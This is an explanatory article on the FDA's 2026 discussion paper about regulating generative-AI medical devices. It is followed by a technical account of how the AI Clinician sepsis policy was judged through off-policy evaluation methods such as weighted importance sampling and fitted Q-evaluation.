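A US bank can start using a language-model assistant and discuss its testing with examiners afterwards, but the maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it, unless the device carries little risk. On 18 August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might judge these devices. Its central idea comes from how medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers.

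The paper is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For AI devices in general, the agency issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

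### How the FDA has cleared AI devices so far

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Manufacturers usually seek authorisation through a 510(k) submission, in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

The manufacturer of software that flags bleeding on head CT scans, for example, states that narrow intended use, names a similar product as the predicate, and tests the software on scans from a representative mix of patients, hospitals and scanners. Radiologists establish the right answer for each scan. If the software flags 184 of 200 scans with bleeding and clears 270 of 300 without, its sensitivity is 92% and its specificity is 90%. A reviewer can compare both figures with the predicate's, but has no such pair to compare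 for a device that accepts any question and replies in free text.

One manufacturer has already got a language model through this process by leaving few decisions to the model. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods, another law firm. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A fixed algorithm then calculates the insulin dose from a plan the patient's doctor set, and by default it can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

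UpDoc's predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, was an insulin-dosing app without a conversational interface. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and never mentions a language model. The evidence for UpDoc consisted of software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. That evidence is reasonable for a fixed dosing rule, but the conversation can still cause harm. For example, if the app recorded a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, the algorithm would apply its dosing rule to the wrong number.

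MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is true only if one excludes a language model that handles just the conversation.

### Updates to a model that someone else owns

Manufacturers change software too often to file a new submission each time. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer specifies future changes, the tests for each one, and the results required before release. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. Covington notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

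UpDoc's plan lets it add new insulins, languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and other ways of entering data. According to the FDA, each change must pass every automated test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Anything outside the plan may need a new submission. The company can accept these strict conditions because every test has a known right answer.

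Such a plan is poorly suited to updates of an outside supplier's language model. The manufacturer has to describe the change in advance, but it may learn of an update only when the supplier announces it or when its own device starts behaving differently. Adding a language changes known parts of an app, whereas a new model can alter every reply, including replies on subjects that nobody thought to retest. A 100% pass rate is also hard to require for free text. The manufacturer can ask the supplier to keep the old version running, but the supplier probably won't do so indefinitely.

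The FDA is considering a different approach, in which the manufacturer would put the modified device through the same tests as the original. The plan would then specify the tests instead of the change. This is sensible, but it can catch only the failures that the tests cover. The manufacturer also has to notice the update. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency's options range from having manufacturers document a change internally to requiring authorisation before it takes effect.

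Manufacturers also lack information about the models they build on. To remedy this, the FDA proposes a voluntary master file, in which a foundation-model developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to without seeing. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to the maker of a gel capsule, who may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug companies that use it. The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

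Perhaps the most useful item on the FDA's list is a commitment to notify device makers of updates, because without it a change control plan may never be used. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose", and the low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that few will disclose much. A device maker might prefer a model with a file to a similar one without, but that preference will influence only developers who care about medical customers.

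### The two risk axes

The FDA's first axis is how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it: non-directive information, such as a risk score for heart disease; information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care; action under a clinician's supervision; and fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is therefore less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information.

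A function's label doesn't determine its rank, and the FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and move on to instructions for the patient, so the agency would consider realistic conversations as a whole. Functions for patients may rank higher than those for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The FDA also counts unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a symptom checker can't get a good safety score by telling everyone to go to hospital.

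*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the standard way of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less supervision makes it more likely that an error reaches the patient. But supervision varies in quality. One doctor might catch 80% of wrong prescriptions, while another who approves almost everything catches only 10%. The device would count as supervised in both cases, so a manufacturer that claims a lower position on the axis because its device is supervised ought to measure how many errors the supervisors catch.

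### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The assessment before sale would have two stages, and the amount of evidence required would depend on the device's risk. The first stage, benchmarking, involves no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical proficiency, including medical knowledge, calculation and communication. Two test whether performance holds up when users reword or repeat questions, and across different patient groups. The tenth applies only to devices that act through tools, and covers planning, recognising tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step.

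The manufacturer would choose the elements that suit its device and set the pass marks in advance. Graders, including any language models used for grading, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would want results for the finished device in its intended configuration, not for the underlying model alone.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the device in real or realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches, in rough order of rigour.

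| Approach | What happens | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | Nobody |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but its output stays out of patient care | Nobody |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | The actors, within the exercise |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output on real cases | Not necessarily anyone |
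| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Patients or clinicians |

When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with how clinicians perform in ordinary practice, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The agency also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it. The choice of comparison can decide the result. For example, a device that missed 8% of urgent skin cancers would do worse than a specialist who missed 5%, but better than a long waiting list that left a patient with a 12% chance of being diagnosed too late.

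Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. More seriously, Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain how a manufacturer should write the requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Pass marks are supposed to follow from those requirements. Without requirements, a manufacturer could set a pass mark of 90% simply because its device scores 92%.

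### Two imagined devices on the grid

Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid needs. Two imagined devices still show what the scheme could require.

The first is a summariser that reads a patient's hospital record and writes a one-page note for the doctor. It gives non-directive information to a professional, so it ranks low on the first axis. It may not be a medical device at all, since the FDA notes that documentation tools may fall outside its rules. Its position on the second axis is less clear, because its errors could range from a wrong appointment date, which matters little, to a missing penicillin allergy, which could kill the patient. The doctor could check the note against the record, but that would mean doing the reading the note is meant to save.

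The manufacturer should therefore concentrate on omissions. Doctors could take several hundred past records and list the facts that any summary must contain, such as allergies, blood thinners and abnormal test results. The manufacturer would then count how many of these facts the device omits, and how many false ones it adds. A shadow deployment in hospitals with different record systems would show whether the results hold there too. A trial of patient outcomes is probably unnecessary, but a small study could test whether doctors who rely on the notes notice errors planted in them.

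The second device interviews patients with high blood pressure, chooses their drugs and sends the prescriptions to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. It belongs near the top of both axes and needs all ten kinds of benchmark. Testers would check that it withholds drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy from pregnant patients, lowers doses for patients with weak kidneys, sends a patient with chest pain to hospital, and doesn't give in to a patient who demands a higher dose. They would also simulate a failed connection to the pharmacy to check that the device doesn't send the same prescription twice.

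Shadow deployment can show how often the prescriber disagrees with doctors, but not how patients would have fared on the drugs it chose. Finding that out requires a prospective trial, preferably a randomised one against ordinary care. Suppose 1% of patients in ordinary care have a serious side effect within a year, and the FDA wants to rule out a rate of 2% or more for the device. If the device is as safe as ordinary care, the trial needs about 1,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rate.

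In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but says that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. For example, one company could rank the summariser by the harm of a typical error and another by the harm of the worst one. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around categories instead of risks. It wants clear criteria and worked examples, which the FDA could supply without changing the scheme.

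### How far the comparison with doctors holds

The FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet, and that nobody could test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input. Medical exams cover a small sample of medicine, and licensing bodies infer from a pass that the doctor is competent in the rest. This inference works because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can calculate a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys can almost certainly also remember what the patient said five minutes ago, so examiners don't need to test for that.

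A language model's abilities may not occur together in this way. It could answer exam questions at a specialist's level and still change its advice when a patient rewords the question, or fail to account for an allergy mentioned early in a long conversation. The exam questions may also have been in its training data, and the FDA lists such contamination among the problems with public benchmarks.

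The ten elements partly meet this objection, because they separately cover several abilities that medical examiners take for granted. Testers can also put a model through 10,000 cases and repeat any of them, which they can't do with a doctor. But the tests could still miss an ability that nobody thought to include. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would drop the language of "competency" and test only the particular tasks a device is for. Task-specific testing seems a better description of the FDA's proposal anyway, since its benchmarks would depend on the intended use.

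The comparison fails more clearly on accountability. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose their licence. In July, campaigners objected in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. The American Medical Association's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal put to the association in March, calls for model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe. Passing the FDA's tests would not make anyone answerable for a device's mistakes, though neither objection shows that the tests would miss unsafe devices.

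### Benchmark scores and results with real users

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study at Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found a large gap between the clinical knowledge in models and what people get from using them. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or treating it at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

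When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, again no better than the control group. Users often gave the model incomplete information or did not take up its correct suggestions.

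The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients, but neither these tests nor standard medical benchmarks predicted the failures with real people. This matters for the FDA's proposal because the agency is considering "virtual patient avatars" for automated testing. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but a manufacturer would have to show this in tests with real people.

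Results can be better when the user is a professional and the tool doesn't depend on good questions. Korom and colleagues, from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Their tool reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly, so the reduction in errors is not yet proof of better health.

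The FDA proposes clinical confirmation because benchmarks may miss such problems with users and workflows. But only some of the five approaches could have revealed the Oxford result. Nobody acts on the output in a retrospective evaluation or a shadow deployment, so a symptom checker that confuses its users could pass both. Tests with trained actors might also miss the problem if the script tells them which symptoms to mention. For a device that patients use alone, confirmation should include untrained people who resemble its future users. The FDA already accepts such studies as evidence of usability, and UpDoc's included patients with varying experience of technology and managing diabetes.

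### Monitoring in exchange for less evidence before sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each model update, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in patients, data or performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before sale covers one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also admits that the change would save its clients money.

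Monitoring protects patients much less when errors are rare and serious. Suppose the autonomous prescriber handles 50,000 consultations a month and makes a dangerous error in one in 1,000 of them, or 50 a month. If clinicians review 500 random consultations each month, they have a 61% chance of seeing none of the errors that month (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). On average they would take about two and a half months to find the first one, and by then the device would have made about 125. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but people won't always recognise that a prescribing error caused a stroke or a fall.

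An automated reviewer could read all 50,000 consultations, and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help. The manufacturer would have to test the reviewer too, as a bank has to test its automated judge. The trade-off seems acceptable for the summariser if doctors can easily report missing facts, but not for the prescriber.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the proposal. The agency has said in earlier guidance that data collected after a device goes on sale may fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept such data. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to impose the proposed controls after sale.

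### The comments and the devices since August

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for a device's safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have a good case where the fault lies in the model or the product. But a hospital that connects a summariser to an incomplete record system can cause omissions that the manufacturer had no chance to test for.

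The FDA does not appear to have authorised any further generative device between the paper's publication and early December 2026. The closest step is a designation for software that uses a foundation model to draft radiology reports, which the company announced in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a manufacturer closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell. A drafted report can cover any abnormality on a scan, so the FDA may soon have to decide what evidence is enough to authorise software that writes free text for a radiologist to sign.

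## The AI Clinician: judging a sepsis treatment policy without trying it on patients

Medical records don't show how patients would have fared on treatments they never received. One of the best-known attempts to estimate this concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. About 250,000 people in the UK develop sepsis each year and 48,000 of them die, according to the trial registration *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, as copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

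In intensive care, doctors treat the falling blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, which is to aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping, and then start vasopressors. It is becoming clear that one target doesn't suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

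### How the system learned to choose doses

A team led from Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The team cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states using k-means clustering, which groups similar data points. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

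The team estimated the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They then found the policy using policy iteration, an algorithm that calculates the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

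The 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 state-action combinations. The records average about 14.4 blocks per patient, so 17,083 patients supply roughly 246,000 blocks, an average of about 13 per combination. Common treatments have far more than 13 and unusual ones far fewer, so the team barred the system from choosing actions that doctors had rarely taken.

The 2018 paper estimated that the AI Clinician's policy had a reliably higher value, on average, than the doctors' policy. In eRI, a second American database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the system recommended, and it rose as the difference between the two grew. The team has since estimated that the system could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms. But no doctor had treated a patient on its advice, so these claims depended on off-policy evaluation, which used only records of what doctors had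 done.

### Importance sampling

The simplest form of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to the patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and doctors give a low dose with probability 0.8 and a high dose with probability 0.2. Of the 20 patients who get the high dose, 18 survive. To evaluate a policy that always gives the high dose, a researcher gives each of those 20 patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because each stands for five patients under the new policy, and gives everyone else a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate is 5 × 18 / 100 = 90%.

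Treatment for sepsis involves a series of decisions. Let b(a | s) be the probability that doctors take action a in state s, and π(a | s) the same probability under the new policy. The probability of a whole record under the new policy is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Under the doctors' policy it is the same product with b in place of π. When the researcher divides the first by the second, the terms for how patients respond to treatment cancel, because the patients' bodies work the same way under either policy. The weight of record i is therefore

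wᵢ = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

If Gᵢ is the return in record i and n is the number of records, the importance-sampling estimate of the new policy's value is (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ. This estimate is correct on average and doesn't require a model of the disease, but it does require that doctors sometimes take every action the new policy would take, and that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

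The estimate can vary wildly. If 25 of the 100 patients had happened to get the high dose and 23 had survived, the estimated survival rate would be 5 × 23 / 100 = 115%. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) avoids such results by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the example this gives 23/25, or 92%. WIS is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of records grows. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the AI Clinician's developers chose WIS for that reason.

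Researchers also have to estimate b, because hospitals record what doctors did but not how likely they were to do it. Small errors in b multiply over the steps. If a researcher underestimates b by 20% at each of ten steps, the record gets more than nine times the weight it should have (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3).

### Running out of matching records

Suppose the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, and doctors match it with probability 0.3 at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Among 17,083 patients, the chance of finding even one complete match is about one in ten.

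Every record that departs from the policy at any step has a weight of zero. If no record matches completely, ordinary importance sampling estimates survival at 0%, and weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives no estimate because it divides zero by zero. If exactly one record matches, it has a weight of about 169,000. Ordinary importance sampling then estimates survival at about 990% if that patient lived, and WIS estimates 100%. If the patient died, both estimate 0%. At 14 steps, close to the real average, the chance of a complete match falls to about five in 100 million.

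A common remedy is to soften the policy, for example by having it take its preferred action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. No record then has a weight of exactly zero, but each departure from the preferred action still greatly reduces a record's weight, so a few records that nearly match the policy determine the result.

The effective sample size measures how bad this is. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision, and the usual approximation is

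ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2. Any off-policy estimate should come with its effective sample size, just as a survey comes with its number of respondents.

The effective sample size needed depends on the size of the claimed effect. About 22.5% of the patients in the AI Clinician's data died, so a 10% relative reduction would be 2.25 percentage points. A researcher needs an effective sample of about 1,300 patients to measure mortality to within that margin at 95% confidence. To get that sample from 17,083 records of ten steps each, doctors would have to match the policy about 77% of the time at every step.

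Actual agreement was probably much lower. To show that the system was not reckless, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken its preferred action more than 5% of the time. This matters for safety because it means most recommendations were things some doctors actually did. But 5% is extremely low for importance sampling, and the rate was 5% or less in the other 237 states.

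In practice, agreement varies between patients. If a patient needs no drugs for two days, their treatment may match the policy at every step, but this almost never happens when a patient's condition changes every few hours. The effective sample can therefore consist mainly of patients who were easy to treat, and the ESS doesn't measure this.

Researchers still have this difficulty with the same data. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) used 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with ten steps per patient and 25 possible actions. One estimator it compared gave meaningless results because the importance weights had almost no overlap, and the researchers left it out of their chart.

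### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches by combining parts of different patients' records. It estimates Q^π(s, a), the expected return from each action, for the new policy. The researcher starts with a rough guess for Q and repeatedly refits it so that, on the recorded steps,

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded state, and the sum covers all actions a′. When Q stops changing, its average over patients' first states, using the new policy's actions, is the estimated value of the policy.

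Suppose 80% of the patients who got a high dose in one state became stable and 20% went into shock. In other records, 90% of stable patients and 50% of those in shock survived after getting the treatment the new policy recommends next. The policy's estimated survival rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, which can be calculated even if no patient received the recommended treatment at both steps.

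This works only if the state captures everything relevant about the patient. If people who become stable after a high dose are weaker than other stable patients, the 90% is too high for them. A neural network can also produce a confident Q for a dose that nobody in that state received, and the method gives no warning when this happens.

A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision it is

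(1/n) Σ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where Q̂ is the model's prediction for the action taken and V̂ is its prediction for the new policy's action. In the first example, suppose the model predicts 80% survival at the high dose. It expects 16 of the 20 patients to live, but 18 do. The correction is 5 × 2 / 100, or 10 points, which brings the estimate to the right answer of 90%. If the model had correctly predicted 90%, the correction would have been zero even with a wrong weight. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are right. For longer treatments, the same correction applies at each step, multiplied by the weights up to that point, so it becomes noisy or disappears when few records match.

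*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) evaluated a successor, AI Clinician II, using WIS, a value model and a weighted doubly robust estimate. All three methods ranked it above both the doctors and the original AI Clinician. This is weaker support than three independent results would be, because the value model and the doubly robust estimate share the same value function and all three methods use the same patients. The researchers also limited each record's weight to between 10^−30 and 10^10, so one patient could count as much as ten billion patients with a weight of 1.

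Komorowski and colleagues checked the original system's transition table by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is good evidence that the table describes ordinary treatment well, but it is much less informative about the AI Clinician's own policy, which depends more on the parts of the table with fewer patients.

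### What doctors saw and the database did not

None of these estimators can correct for information that is missing from the records. A doctor may give a higher dose because a patient looks grey and confused, but the database may not record the patient's appearance. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), treatment decisions in these data probably used unrecorded information.

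In the invented example below, all 2,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half look well and half look ill. The dose has no effect. Of the patients who look well, 10% die, compared with 40% of those who look ill.

| Patients | Low dose | Deaths on low dose | High dose | Deaths on high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who look well | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 who look ill | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 |
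| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

A policy that recommends the low dose for everyone has a true mortality of 25%, the same as the doctors'. But importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all estimate it at 16%, because the data they use don't record who looked ill. Having ten times as many patients would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

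The bias in this example could also explain why mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the system's. In the table, mortality is 16% when the dose matches the recommendation and 34% when it doesn't, even though the recommendation is worthless. The eRI data came from different hospitals, so they can help show whether the pattern is peculiar to Boston, but they don't remove this bias, because doctors everywhere respond to what they see.

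*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) made several objections of this kind. In most of its runs, WIS ranked a policy of never giving any drug above the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that WIS discards everyone who received a drug, so it evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They said their own system did not have this bias, because on average it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

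The explanation is correct, but it means that WIS can rank a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care. A higher average dose doesn't rule out the same fault in the AI Clinician's score. To rule it out, the developers would have to report how ill the patients with the largest weights were compared with the other patients.

*Position* (2024), a critique of research on RL treatment policies, also found that results varied greatly with the evaluation measure and with how researchers defined the decision problem. In its more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, random policies sometimes scored higher than trained ones. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends comparing RL with simple rules and with supervised learning. An examiner can also test the evaluation method itself by using it to score bad policies, such as random doses or no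 treatment. If these score higher than the care that doctors gave, the method's score for the new policy tells us little.

### Rewards, rare doses and four-hour blocks

Jeter and colleagues also questioned the reward, and wanted more attention to short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. This is a good argument against rewarding blood pressure. But rewarding survival gives the system only one result per patient for about 14 decisions, so it has little information about which decisions helped.

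Rare treatments cause a third problem. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 criticism that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients, because ordinary treatments have reliably poor results in these patients while unusual ones may look good by chance. Suppose 50% of patients in a severe state survive on the usual dose, and the other 24 doses each have 20 patients and a true survival rate of 45%. The highest survival rate observed among those 24 doses will typically be about 67%, and the system will choose that dose.

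The AI Clinician restricts rare actions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a dose can be common enough to be allowed and still have been given to too few patients for a reliable estimate. Later safety work defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and limited the system's actions to make hazardous choices less likely.

As an example of odd treatment, Jeter and colleagues described a patient whose blood pressure stayed around 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while doctors hardly changed the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues called the example cherry-picked and noted that it came from a different model, which Jeter and colleagues had trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Those are fair objections to using the case against the AI Clinician. But Komorowski and colleagues also suggested that "external factors" probably explained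 the doctors' decisions, and off-policy evaluation is unreliable when such factors are missing from the data.

Komorowski and colleagues accept that off-policy evaluation is very difficult. They helped write the guidelines on reinforcement learning in health care that Gottesman and others published in January 2019. The guidelines call for checking whether the system had access to everything that influenced doctors' decisions, how much of the data is relevant to the new policy, and whether the system will behave as intended with future patients.

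The last of these depends partly on timing. Suppose a block runs from 8:00 to 12:00 and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:00. The block's average blood pressure includes the drug's effect. If researchers treat that average as the state in which the doctor chose the dose, the system learns from a measurement that nobody had at 9:00 and that it wouldn't have when making the same decision at the bedside. Researchers can prevent this by building each state only from measurements made before the action.

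Using fixed blocks also means assuming that doctors make decisions at regular intervals, which they don't. In a simulated trial in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, policies trained on fixed blocks adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Standard evaluation on old records could not detect this weakness if the researchers had cut those records into the same blocks.

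### Distilling the policy into a decision tree

Doctors can't easily check a policy stored as a table of 750 states or as a neural network. In policy distillation, researchers train a simpler model to copy the policy. They run the original policy on many recorded patient states and fit a decision tree that predicts its recommendations from the patients' measurements. One branch might be "if average arterial pressure is below 60 and lactate is above 4, give a high vasopressor dose and little fluid". The tree's fidelity is the share of states in which it agrees with the original policy.

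Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the Q of each action, on MIMIC-III sepsis data. They then distilled the policies into shallow trees that copied either the chosen action, the probability of each action, or the Q values used to choose it. The last two keep information about close decisions that is lost when a tree copies only the action. The trees' fidelity was at least 0.998.

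At that level, the tree and the network differ in at most 20 of every 10,000 decisions. Someone should review those decisions, because they could all concern the same rare and dangerous condition. A hospital could also use the tree instead of the network. The tree would then be the policy, so doctors would no longer have to ask whether it explained the policy faithfully.

A shallow tree has few branches, so it can match nearly all of the original policy's decisions only if that policy is fairly simple on those patients. If the network recommended the same dose for everyone, a tree with no branches would have a fidelity of 1. Validators should report how often the tree recommends each dose. They should also evaluate the policy separately, because a tree can reproduce a harmful policy perfectly.

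### Whether agreement with doctors is evidence of benefit

Lan and colleagues also report that agreement with doctors rose from 0.231 to 0.906. The increase came from behaviour cloning, not from the trees. Behaviour cloning adds a penalty during the network's training for departing from what doctors did, and a stronger penalty makes the network imitate them more closely.

Greater agreement does make evaluation easier. If agreement were the same at each of ten steps, an agreement of 0.231 would give about four complete matches in ten million records, while 0.906 would give 37 in 100, or over 6,000 among 17,083 patients. Greater agreement also makes extreme doses less likely and probably makes doctors more willing to use the system.

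But a policy that agreed with doctors every time would give patients exactly the care they get now. Any benefit has to come from the 9.4% of decisions where the policy and the doctors differ, and the agreement score doesn't measure whether those changes help. Behaviour cloning raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.906, so it must have changed at least two-thirds of the network's decisions. Lan and colleagues report that this didn't reduce the policy's estimated value. Either most of those dose changes hardly matter to patients, or the evaluation doesn't distinguish good doses from bad ones.

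A high agreement score may not require much skill. Doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one block to the next, so a rule that always repeats the last dose might agree with them most of the time. Researchers should report that rule's score next to the network's.

A system that imitates doctors can also copy decisions that made sense only for reasons missing from the data. When doctors and a family decide that further treatment would only prolong suffering, staff may withdraw vasopressors and give comfort care. The record then shows a very sick patient with collapsing blood pressure whose doctors stopped the drug. From such records, the system could learn to withhold vasopressors from the patients who need them most.

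A network that had learned this pattern could still score well on agreement. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard measures, including fitted Q-evaluation, assess how well a system imitates doctors but cannot detect whether it follows clinical principles. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in controlled ways and checking the system's response against sepsis guidelines. For example, if testers lower only the recorded blood pressure, the recommended vasopressor dose should not normally fall. Such a test needs no matching records and can expose a dangerous policy, but it can't show that a policy saves lives.

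### From shadow mode to the bedside

In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was far from ready for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing first. They planned two small studies before a large trial.

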